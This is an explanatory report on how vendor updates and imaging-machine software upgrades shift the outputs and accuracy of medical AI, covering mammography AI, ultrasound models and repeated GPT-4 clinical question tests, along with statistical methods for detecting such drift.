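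The radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening. Another 200 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, usually after both radiologists had seen nothing wrong. For both kinds together, the AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.928.

| Examinations that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
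| False positives (3,071) | 774 | 963 |
| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 |

The new version gave the top score to more of the false positives, the women whom radiologists called back but who turned out not to have cancer. It also gave the top score to about 400 more women who had neither a cancer diagnosis nor an unnecessary callback. Its top group was therefore slightly larger overall, which may alone explain some of the extra cancers in it, but the higher AUROC shows that the ranking improved too.

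For interval cancers, the totals suggest that nothing happened. The individual scores show a good deal of movement.

| | Scored 10 in both versions | Entered the top score | Left the top score | Below 10 in both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 | 737 |
| Interval cancers | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 | 200 |
| All cancers | 697 | 81 | 35 | 124 | 937 |

If a screening program treats a score of 10 as a flag, the update produced 35 negative flips and 81 gains among the cancers. The flips were much more common among interval cancers. Of the cancers that version 1.7 had flagged, version 2.1 did not flag 11 of the 642 screening cancers (2%) and 24 of the 90 interval cancers (27%). Radiologists had found the screening cancers without AI, so a flag could have added something only for the interval cancers. In 20 of the 24 interval cancers that version 2.1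 no longer flagged, both radiologists had given the lowest score, meaning a normal result.

The count of 24 probably overstates how many cancers the old version had actually detected. A tenth of all examinations score 10, so about 20 of the 200 interval cancers would score 10 even if the software could detect no sign of them. Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the software had marked the place where the cancer later appeared. They cite earlier reviews that classed 20% to 30% of interval cancers as ones radiologists could have caught, which would be 40 to 60 of these 200, but 113 scored 10 in at least one version. Some of those scores, whether gained or lost, were probably due to chance.

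The 11 screening cancers are harder to explain. In an earlier study from the same program, Transpara had marked the correct location of every screening cancer that scored 10. Three of the 11 had looked at least moderately suspicious to both radiologists. Six of the ten invasive cancers with a known grade were grade 3, the most aggressive, compared with nine of 45 among the cancers that entered the top score. Ten cancers are far too few to establish a pattern, but the difference would be worth checking in a larger sample, since a simple count gives a lost aggressive tumor the same weight as a gained slow-growing one. Larsen and colleagues call it surprising that an update lowered the score of any cancer found at screening, and they found no obvious reason for the changes.

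The study covers two breast centers, one AI product and one model of mammography machine. Changing the machine alone can shift AI results.

### A test designed for human readers

A screening program that wants to check an update before using it can't wait two years for interval cancers to appear. The UK already has mammograms with known outcomes, which it uses to test the people who read them. Everyone who reads mammograms for the National Health Service's breast screening program has to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that regularly sends out sets of 60 difficult cases. *Keeping AI on Track* (Taib, James and colleagues, 2025) used ten of these sets to compare two successive versions of a commercial product, Lunit Insight MMG. More than 1,200 human readers had read the same 600 cases between 2012 and 2023.

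The two versions did about equally well. The AUROC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, and specificity was 87.4% and 88.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Human readers had an average specificity of 79.0%. The newer version also found significantly more of the cancers than the average reader, 88.7% versus 83.2%.

In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) tested version 1.1.7.1 on what appear to be the same 600 cases. This is probably the older version, because its specificity was also 87.4%. It located 287 of 328 cancers. The newer version's 88.7% would be 291.

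The update seems to have helped the software find four more cancers on balance, which was enough to make its lead over the average reader statistically significant (p = 0.12 at 287 cancers, p = 0.04 at 291). The threshold mattered more than the update, though those two results alone might suggest that the update made an important difference. When Taib and colleagues lowered the threshold from the recommended 10 to 4.5, which brought specificity down to the human average, version 1.1.7.1 found 298 cancers.

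A net gain of four could also hide many cancers that were newly detected or newly missed, and comparing totals is a weak way to find the missed ones. If an update cut sensitivity by five percentage points, or about 16 of the 328 cancers, the difference between the two totals would be statistically significant in a standard test less than half the time. Comparing the results for each cancer would be far more likely to reveal the drop. If the new version missed 16 cancers that the old one had detected, and detected none that the old one had missed, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

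The related paper also checked whether the software marked the right place. The software's AUROC was 0.942 when it only had to pick the right breast and 0.929 when it also had to locate the cancer, so some of its answers were correct by accident, as some of the top scores in Norway may have been. Lunit paid for this paper but had no part in producing it.

The great advantage of PERFORMS is speed. The outcomes are already known, so testers can score a new version as soon as it has read the images. But the cases are deliberately hard, and 27% of the breasts have cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of the Norwegian examinations. A screening program could learn very little about its own false alarms from the PPV on such a test.

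The reference set also has to be updated as the software changes. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears Updated Version of 3D Mammography Algorithm from Lunit* that version 1.2 of this other Lunit product can compare a mammogram with up to two earlier ones and gives users a choice of thresholds. Testing that version properly would require including the earlier mammograms in the reference set, and the results would hold only for the threshold tested.

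### What radiologists would have done

In a TB program that follows the score strictly, the threshold determines who gets an Xpert test, so a patient whose score drops below it goes home without one. In breast screening, a radiologist makes the decision. The radiologists in Norway read the mammograms years before Larsen and colleagues ran the software on them, and those in the UK took their tests without it, so neither study can show how a new version would change what radiologists do.

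Radiologists may miss a cancer even when the software flags it, because they know that most flags are false and dismiss them. About 94% of the women to whom version 2.1 gave the top score had no cancer diagnosis before the next screening round. Radiologists might therefore have dismissed the flags on many of the 24 interval cancers too. For the same reason, the 23 interval cancers that entered the top score can't all be counted as cancers that a radiologist would have caught earlier. The data also don't show how many of the extra 189 false positives would still have led to a callback, or how many more women radiologists would have called back because of the new flags.

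A missing flag could also do harm. A radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgment. Some screening programs also use the score to decide how many people read the mammogram. In MASAI, a randomized trial in Malmö, Sweden, two radiologists read the examinations that Transpara scored 10, and one read the rest. Under that rule, the 35 cancers that left the top score would each have had one reader instead of two. AI-supported reading with version 1.7 found 29% more cancers at screening in the trial than standard double reading did. Larsen and colleagues think version 2.1 might do even better, but nobody has repeated the trial with it.

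The old records may even make the new version look less accurate than it is. In Norway, a cancer counted only if radiologists found it at that screening or doctors diagnosed it within two years. If version 2.1 picked up an early cancer that nobody noticed until the next round, the result would count as a false alarm. Some of the 400 or so extra women with a top score may have had such cancers.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* follows a product in live use whose developer installed updates in the ninth and fifteenth months of monitoring. Tests after each update showed better accuracy. The first update also made the software report fibrocystic changes, which are benign, after radiologists had asked for more clinically relevant functions. The new marks could affect how radiologists read an image, but a test of diagnostic accuracy would not detect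 that effect.

In Denmark, *AI in Diagnostic Radiology* compared two versions of a product for detecting hand and ankle fractures and examined whether its output changed radiographers' assessments. The researchers treated the radiographers' reports as the correct answers, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with staff, and an update that found fractures the staff had missed would have scored worse.

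Breast screening programs could use the same method as four US health systems did for Epic's sepsis model. Radiologists would work with the new version while the old one ran in the background, with its results hidden from them. The screening program would then look up every woman whom only the old version had flagged. It would learn fairly soon whether radiologists had called her back anyway. If they hadn't, it would have to wait for the next screening round to find out whether they had missed a cancer.

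## A mammography machine upgrade that tripled AI recalls

In northeast Scotland, an AI product for breast screening began to recommend calling back about three times as many women, although its vendor had not changed it. A software upgrade to the X-ray machines had altered the images the AI read.

Researchers in Aberdeen published the case in 2023. They ran Mia, an AI made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia had played no part in these women's care, so the extra recall recommendations affected nobody. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends calling the woman back if the score reaches a threshold. Its AUROC was 0.95 for cancers found at screening.

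Mia's preset threshold was unsuitable even before the upgrade was discovered. Nobody had evaluated Mia on the program's Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. At the vendor's preset threshold of 0.11, Mia's recall rate on the test set was 48.3%, compared with 5.4% for the first human reader. Kheiron calculated a local threshold of 0.29 from a separate sample of the program's examinations.

The researchers then plotted the recall rate month by month and found that it jumped on a different date for each of four machines. Every image file has a header containing technical data about how the machine made the image. The headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

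| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.29 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The different dates make a change in the patients an unlikely cause, since that would probably have affected all the machines at once. The human readers' accuracy also held steady.

Kheiron solved the problem by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. Mia's recall rate on the test set fell to 13.0%. Mia would have called back 277 of the 303 women with cancer (91.4%), compared with 298 at the preset threshold and 261 for the first human reader.

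The upgrade clearly changed Mia's output, but whether it also made Mia worse at telling cancers from healthy breasts is less clear. Only 66 of the program's 450 cancers came from images made after an upgrade, so only a large loss of sensitivity would have been detectable. Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases from one upgraded machine to set the new threshold reliably. A program would have almost no such cases a week after an upgrade.

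The center later used Mia in live screening, as de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Staff looked again whenever Mia flagged a woman whom the usual readers had cleared, and found 11 more cancers among 10,889 women. Because of the earlier results, the center paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study.

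Even so, Mia flagged 14.6% of the women, up from 13.0%. Kheiron had advised recalibrating the thresholds first, but time and governance constraints prevented this. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation, or a change to the machine's software before the study began, could explain the increase. Random sampling alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large among so many women. The center had also moved from version 2.0.1 of Mia to version 3, so the AI may have contributed.

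### How much the machines vary

Few screening programs have machines that all produce images in the same way. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected header data for 498 UK mammography machines, recorded between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one center used custom image processing.

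The software also changed at irregular intervals. Among 26 Hologic machines that one physics department tested between 2011 and 2024, one version stayed in use for ten years and others for one or two. Manufacturers' release notes sometimes omit changes, and hospitals cannot always reverse a bad upgrade.

The audit measured settings rather than AI performance, so it can't show how many of these differences would affect an AI product. The images' appearance is a poor guide to this, since Mackenzie and colleagues describe the Scottish upgrade as a change in sharpness hardly visible to the human eye. They also identify the upgrade as Hologic's version 1.10.0.412, not 1.8. The release notes for that version list a higher dose for small breasts and optional changes to how the software displays the breast's edge and implants. Nobody has established which change in the images raised Mia's scores.

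In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. ProFound scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each type.

| Machine | Flagged at shared threshold of 23 | Sensitivity | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity |
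|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. A separate threshold for Philips images reduced that to eight, but radiologists reading without AI had missed only two. Blum and colleagues suspect the product was trained on too few images from this machine. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If that is the cause, the program should either get a better-trained model for Philips images or not use the AI on them.

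The study included only 130 cancers, and the researchers tested each threshold on the same data they had used to choose it, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the product's license covered all three machines, and neither the screening program nor its radiologists had known beforehand that the scores differed so much. A radiologist who reads images from all three could easily assume that a score of 16 means the same thing on each machine.

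Google's breast screening system had a similar problem in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on stored mammograms from five UK services. Its recall rate was 6.3% on images from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on images from the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Scotland.

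The researchers then ran the system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it influence patient care. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. After two weeks, its recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. They couldn't yet know how many cancers it had missed, so they made the thresholds stricter based on the recall rate instead.

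The aim was to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. One service just managed it, with 6.7% against 4.7%, but the other was still at 10% against 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues suggest newer machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of patients as possible causes. The study can't separate their effects, but the AI's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new images, which suggests that the thresholds caused most of the problem.

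### One ultrasound update, three results

An equipment update can also change how well a model ranks patients, and the effect can differ between models. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of a breast lump from the speed of a wave passing through it. Cancers tend to be stiffer than benign lumps. A software update widened the range of speeds the system could report, and the average reading rose from about 3 to about 5 meters per second.

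The researchers trained several models on readings taken with the old software from 1,288 patients. They then tested the models on 385 other patients whose lumps doctors had measured with both versions.

| Model | AUROC with old software | AUROC with updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS, a regression model | 0.894 | 0.847 |

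The new readings probably contained more information about the lumps, and two of the models could use it even though they had not been trained on such readings. The third model's decline was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). These were research models, not commercial products, but the results suggest that one hospital's good experience with an equipment update is weak evidence of how the update will affect a hospital that uses a different AI product.

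No new threshold would restore the third model's AUROC.

### Charting the share of cases flagged

The jump in Scotland was visible in Mia's output alone, so a screening program using it live could have noticed the problem without knowing any diagnoses. The usual tool for this is a control chart, which plots a figure over time and triggers an alarm when it crosses limits set around its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that the chart's designer has to keep false alarms rare while detecting important changes quickly.

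A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is a type of control chart that adds up evidence case by case. Suppose a program expects the AI to flag 13% of scans and wants to know if the odds of a flag have doubled. Each scan changes a running total by the logarithm of how much likelier its result would be if they had:

- A flagged scan adds ln(2 ÷ 1.13), or 0.57.
- An unflagged scan subtracts ln(1.13), or 0.12.

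The 1.13 is 0.87 + 2 × 0.13, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The total never goes below zero. While the flag rate stays at 13%, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays low. If the rate rises to 39%, the total grows by about 0.15 per scan on average and would reach an alarm limit of 5 after about 34 scans.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried such charts on two commercial products that read chest X-rays. They adjusted the expected rate for each patient's age and sex, and made separate charts for increases and decreases in each finding, such as a mass in the chest. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

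Most findings were stable across 898 stored X-rays from one hospital group, but four charts raised an alarm. Neither vendor had updated its product. The alarms may reflect changes in the patients or images, or they may be due to chance, since each chart had a 5% probability of a false alarm. A product with 20 findings and two charts for each would produce two false alarms on average. The study therefore shows that hospitals can run the charts, but not that the charts would detect a real update.

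The platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers collected the second hospital group's data too late, so they lost its results for both the charts and the images. A hospital that suspected an update had happened two months earlier would also have found the raw data gone.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a change, and an AI can get worse without setting one off. Luis and colleagues also tracked how often staff accepted the AI's findings. Acceptance rose over ten sessions at one hospital group, but without diagnoses the researchers couldn't tell whether staff had learned when to trust the AI or had become less critical of it.

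### Comparing the images

Another approach is to monitor the AI's input images. A separate model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its appearance. Similar images get similar numbers, so software can measure how far a new image is from the usual ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* plots these distances on a control chart.

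Luis and colleagues applied the idea to the same 898 X-rays and found 78 unusual images. They report that 90% of these had real quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient. Hospitals can correct such problems. However, the test involved individual odd images rather than a machine upgrade that alters every image slightly. An embedding model might also miss a subtle change in sharpness that strongly affects the product.

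Embeddings can also help find the AI's mistakes. In *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, Carey previewed a conference presentation by a Stanford group that trained a model on the hospital's own head scans and reports. The group used the model to measure how far each new scan was from earlier scans without brain bleeds. The vendor's AI had detected 64% of bleeds. Using these distances to flag additional scans raised this to 75% or 81%, depending on the threshold, with a moderate rise in false positives.

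If the vendor replaces the AI but the machines stay the same, the images and their embeddings don't change, so monitoring the images alone would miss the update. A hospital that wants to detect both machine and AI updates has to monitor the AI's output as well.

### Asking five other models

Stanford's ensemble monitor compares a product's answer with those of five other models trained for the same task. It needs no access to the product's internal workings, which vendors usually keep secret. The radiologist can have more confidence in the product's answer if all five models agree with it, and should take a closer look if most disagree.

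*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) tested the monitor on 2,919 head scans, using an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding in the brain.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of these, nearly a quarter, all five models made the same mistake. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Agreement among all five models can therefore falsely reassure radiologists on difficult scans, where they most need a warning.

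The value of a warning also depended on how common bleeds were. When the product reported a bleed, the accuracy gained from warnings far outweighed the false alarms. When it reported no bleed, warnings were worthwhile only if about 30% of patients had a bleed. If only 5% did, as among some outpatients, warnings raised accuracy by at most 0.4% but caused false alarms in 1.4% of cases.

Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they did not test this. The method should work better for a vendor update than for a machine upgrade. The five models stay fixed when the vendor changes its product, so a shift in agreement would point to the product. A machine upgrade could affect the product and the five models in the same way and leave agreement unchanged. Even after a vendor update, a drop in agreement would not prove that the product had got worse, because a better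 version might disagree more often with the five models when they are wrong.

A hospital also needs labeled scans to build the monitor. The full training set had 18,370 scans, and the benefit of adding more leveled off after about 10,000. The Stanford group also reports in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) that the monitor's performance varied by patients' gender, age and race.

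### Correcting scores without diagnoses

Some changes can also be corrected without diagnoses. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that matches the AI's new scores to its old ones by rank. If a score of 0.6 is higher than 90% of scores since the upgrade, the software replaces it with the score that was higher than 90% of scores before the upgrade. The old threshold then flags about the same share of patients as before. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, Mia's vendor.

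The researchers simulated a machine upgrade by sharpening mammograms, which immediately shifted their model's balance of sensitivity and specificity. Their correction method soon restored the balance using only the previous two weeks' images. In their other tests, 250 examinations from a new machine were enough to correct the scores.

The method assumes that the share of patients with the disease hasn't changed and that the AI still ranks patients as well as it did. If cancer became more common, the method would hold down the flag rate when it should rise. It also can't repair a drop in AUROC like the one in the ultrasound study. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of the change is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so someone can investigate.

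Automatic correction also makes a control chart of the corrected flag rate almost useless, because the correction keeps that rate steady even if the AI has got worse. A program that uses automatic correction should also chart the original scores.

### One day or ten months

A threefold rise in the flag rate takes far less time to detect than a moderate loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a program screens 100 women a day and the AI normally flags 13% of them, as Mia did with its corrected thresholds. The daily figure would have a standard error of √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 100), or 3.4 percentage points. If an upgrade raised the rate to 39%, the first day's figure would probably be more than seven standard errors above normal.

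Rates in real programs vary more than this formula implies. Mia's monthly rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade, and Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week. Limits based on a program's own past results would be wider, but they would still catch a jump to 39% very quickly.

The signal would be much weaker if only one of five machines had the upgrade. The program's overall rate would rise from 13% to about 18%, which is one and a half standard errors on the first day. A separate chart for that machine would show a rise of more than three standard errors from 20 scans. The header of each image identifies the machine and its software version, so a program can chart each machine and software version separately.

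Sensitivity can be measured only in women who have cancer. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 91% to 85%, a screening program would need about 175 of these women to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The Scottish program found 450 cancers among 55,916 women, or 8 per 1,000. At that rate, finding 175 cancers means screening about 21,700 women. At 100 women a day, this would take 217 weekdays, or ten months. The Scottish program would have needed about 14 months at its own pace.

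Kelly and colleagues similarly estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of patients takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They equate this to 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but their London deployment had 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and at that rate it would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

These figures count only cancers found at screening. Interval cancers can take up to three years to appear in the UK.

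A program can't use the flag rate to detect quickly that the AI is missing more cancers. If the AI stopped flagging 6% of cancers and nothing else changed, the overall flag rate would fall from 13% to 12.95%, or about one fewer woman in every 2,000. A program would need about three million scans to detect that drop reliably.

Hospitals can check an AI update much faster with a reference set, but its stored mammograms can't show the effect of a machine upgrade. De Vries and colleagues suggest checking the AI with realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that staff can X-ray before and after a change. But Mackenzie and colleagues warn that image processing may treat a phantom differently from a real breast. They would prefer to train AI on the machine's unprocessed images, which change less from one software version to the next. Hospitals rarely keep these images. If they did, and the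 manufacturer allowed it, they could run old examinations through the new image processing before upgrading a machine and see how the AI's scores changed.

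## GPT-4 on the same clinical questions at different dates

Written questions make a convenient reference set because scanner upgrades can't alter them. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%.

In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy fell much further, from 97.6% on 500 primes in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite.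 They concluded that neither version could identify primes and that the update had only reversed GPT-4's usual guess.

Their reply distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model gains its capabilities during pretraining, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning comes afterward, is much cheaper, and shapes how the model responds. Companies fine-tune regularly, so a model's behavior can change a great deal while its capabilities stay about the same.

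The 84% and 51% come from the later version of the study, which added 500 composites, so the objection to an all-prime test doesn't apply to them directly. If GPT-4 did as well on the primes as before, it got about 70% of the composites right in March and nearly all of them in June. The June version was probably answering "composite" almost every time, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the March version did better than the 50% a fixed guess would score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with factors below 30, which made their test harder and may explain why they saw no ability in either version. The June version also tended to ignore the instruction to reason step by step and just answered yes or no, which explains part of the drop.

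A change in output format may matter to a deployer as much as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to return only computer code. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%. Software that ran the answers directly would have broken even though GPT-4 had become better at programming. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Its answers matched the required format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because the June version capitalized the first letter.

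A product like Hyperscribe, which turns a model's text into structured record entries, could fail in the same way. The vendor could fix such a fault in its own software, for example by deleting the extra marks, but it couldn't restore a lost ability that way.

The study also included US medical licensing questions. GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers differed between the versions. Between 4% and 8% of the questions were therefore negative flips, and up to 4% were gains.

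### Four clinical repeats

Several groups have since repeated clinical questions months apart.

In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read transcripts of follow-up calls from a Chinese trial of heart scans. GPT-4 answered five questions about each call, such as whether the patient had died or been in the hospital. Experienced follow-up staff set the reference answers. The repeat test used calls from one hospital, which supplied 321 recordings.

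Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues wrote 102 questions based on European guidelines and asked ChatGPT-4 all of them three times in 2024 (*Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, 2025). Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 191 practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam, with and without the answer options (*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, 2026). Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues gave three chatbots 12 cases of thyroid nodules or thyroid cancer and compared the answers with guidelines (*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making*, 2026).

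| Test | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial calls, agreement with staff | 87.5% (September 2023) | 83.4% (January 2024) | 87.3% (April 2025) |
| Bowel disease, true or false | 92.2% (day 0) | 92.2% (day 15) | 98.0% (day 180) |
| Bowel disease, multiple choice | 90.2% (day 0) | 92.2% (day 15) | 84.3% (day 180) |
| UK licensing, with options | 88.0% (June 2023) | 93.7% (December 2024) | |
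| UK licensing, without options | 68.1% (June 2023) | 81.7% (December 2024) | |
| Thyroid cases, ChatGPT | 8 of 12 (April 2024) | 10 of 12 (March 2025) | |
| Thyroid cases, Copilot | 8 of 12 (April 2024) | 10 of 12 (March 2025) | |
| Thyroid cases, Gemini | 5 of 12 (April 2024) | 6 of 12 (March 2025) | |

For the trial calls, the first and last agreement figures are almost the same, but GPT-4 was making different mistakes. Its sensitivity fell from 96.1% to 94.7% and then 91.7%, while its specificity fell from 90.8% to 80.8% and then rose to 97.5%. By April 2025, GPT-4 missed 8.3% of the true "yes" answers, about twice the rate in September 2023, and gave far fewer false "yes" answers. This resembles the effect of raising the threshold for a "yes". A trial team that tracked only agreement would have seen a dip and a full recovery, and could have overlooked the extra missed events.

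### Counting only the results that changed

ChatGPT-4 answered 47 of the 51 multiple-choice bowel questions correctly on day 15 and 43 on day 180, a drop of eight percentage points. Ozturk and colleagues cite the fluctuation as a reason to revalidate the product routinely. Their published percentages show that seven answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right.

McNemar's test uses only those ten questions. The other 41 had the same result both times, so they carry no information about whether the product got better or worse. If nothing had changed except chance variation in the answers, each of the ten would have been as likely to move one way as the other, like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally likely outcomes. The number of outcomes with three or fewer heads is

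1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176

Three or fewer tails are as likely as seven or more, so the probability of a split at least as uneven as seven to three is 2 × 176 ÷ 1,024, or 0.34. An unchanged product would produce a difference this large about one time in three. With ten changed questions, only a split of at least nine to one (p = 0.02) would be significant at the usual 5% level.

This result doesn't show that ChatGPT-4 stayed the same. With so few questions, the test would miss many real declines.

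The thyroid study is smaller still. If ChatGPT had gained two cases and lost none, the p-value would be 0.5. Effraimidis and colleagues ran no significance tests and present their figures as descriptive. They report that ChatGPT and Copilot each moved toward the guidelines in three cases and away in two. That would be a net gain of one, but their totals show a gain of two. Some changes made no difference to quality. In one case, ChatGPT switched between two options that the guidelines consider equally acceptable.

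### A p-value of 1.00 for a 13.6-point rise

Baskaran and colleagues used McNemar's test on the licensing questions. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on questions with answer options (reported p = 0.027) and by 13.6 points on those without (reported p = 1.00).

The second figure is impossible. A p-value of 1.00 requires gains and losses to be equal or nearly so, but ChatGPT got 130 questions right in the first round and 156 in the second, a net gain of 26. Only 35 answers were wrong in the second round, so at most 35 can have gone from right to wrong, in which case 61 went from wrong to right. That split gives the largest possible p-value, about 0.011.

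The paper's results can be checked more closely by subject, because in each subject only one combination of gains and losses fits both the scores and the reported p-value.

| Subject | Right in 2023 | Right in 2024 | Reported p | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (57) | 48 | 52 | 0.125 | 4 | 0 |
| Investigation (27) | 17 | 19 | 0.687 | 4 | 2 |
| Core knowledge (32) | 23 | 27 | 0.344 | 7 | 3 |
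| Management (43) | 22 | 32 | 0.052 | 16 | 6 |
| Pharmacology (32) | 20 | 26 | 0.146 | 9 | 3 |
| All (191) | 130 | 156 | 1.00 | 40 | 14 |

A split of 40 gains to 14 losses has a p-value of about 0.0005, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 14 losses, or negative flips, were 11% of the questions ChatGPT had answered correctly in 2023. For the questions with options, the reported p-value of 0.027 is consistent with 16 gains and five losses.

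It is harder to say what improved. Baskaran and colleagues credit better clinical reasoning, but they had left web browsing on, and the exam papers and their answers are freely available online. The later product may have been better at finding the answers, or its model may have seen them in training. A doctor also had to use some discretion in grading the free-text answers, in two rounds 18 months apart. A slightly more generous standard in the second round would have raised the score, but could not have affected the multiple-choice result.

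### A chat product and a dated snapshot

In these studies, "GPT-4" refers to two different kinds of thing. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, which are fixed versions that OpenAI offered through its API. Their results show what a developer would face when switching from one to the other, but they don't show that either snapshot changed after its release.

The bowel, licensing and thyroid studies used chat websites, where the company can change the model or anything around it without changing the name in the menu, such as "GPT-4" in ChatGPT. Users can't keep any of it fixed. Some of the differences also weren't silent updates. Google's Gemini went from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro between the two thyroid tests, and Effraimidis and colleagues list the ChatGPT version as GPT-3.5, not GPT-4. Shi and colleagues give dated names for five other models in their results but identify GPT-4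 only by the month of the test.

Tests of the ChatGPT website are the relevant ones for a doctor who uses ChatGPT directly. They are weaker evidence about a vendor's product that sends requests to a dated snapshot of the model, with the vendor's own instructions and settings.

### Random variation between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so most of the 27% came from the difference between versions.

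The licensing study asked each question once at each date, in each format. McNemar's test can still detect an overall rise or fall from such data, because random variation moves questions in both directions about equally. But a single run at each date can't show which of the 14 newly missed questions the later product would get wrong consistently and which it got wrong by chance. If gains and losses cancel out, it also can't distinguish an update that changed many answers from random variation.

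When Ozturk and colleagues repeated 51 multiple-choice questions, about six results changed within the first 15 days, compared with ten over the following five and a half months.

Some products vary more than others when given the same case repeatedly. Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues asked four chat products to grade how ill 20 fictional patients were before surgery (*Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 2026). Each product graded each case nine times over three days in January 2026. Claude gave the same grade all nine times in all 20 cases, Gemini in 19, ChatGPT in 18 and Perplexity in 14. Researchers who gave Perplexity these cases once in each of two months might see several grades change without any update.

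Repeating questions on a single day may understate this variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), a study of political questions, found that every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The test took place just before the US midterm elections, and the news may have contributed to the day-to-day differences.

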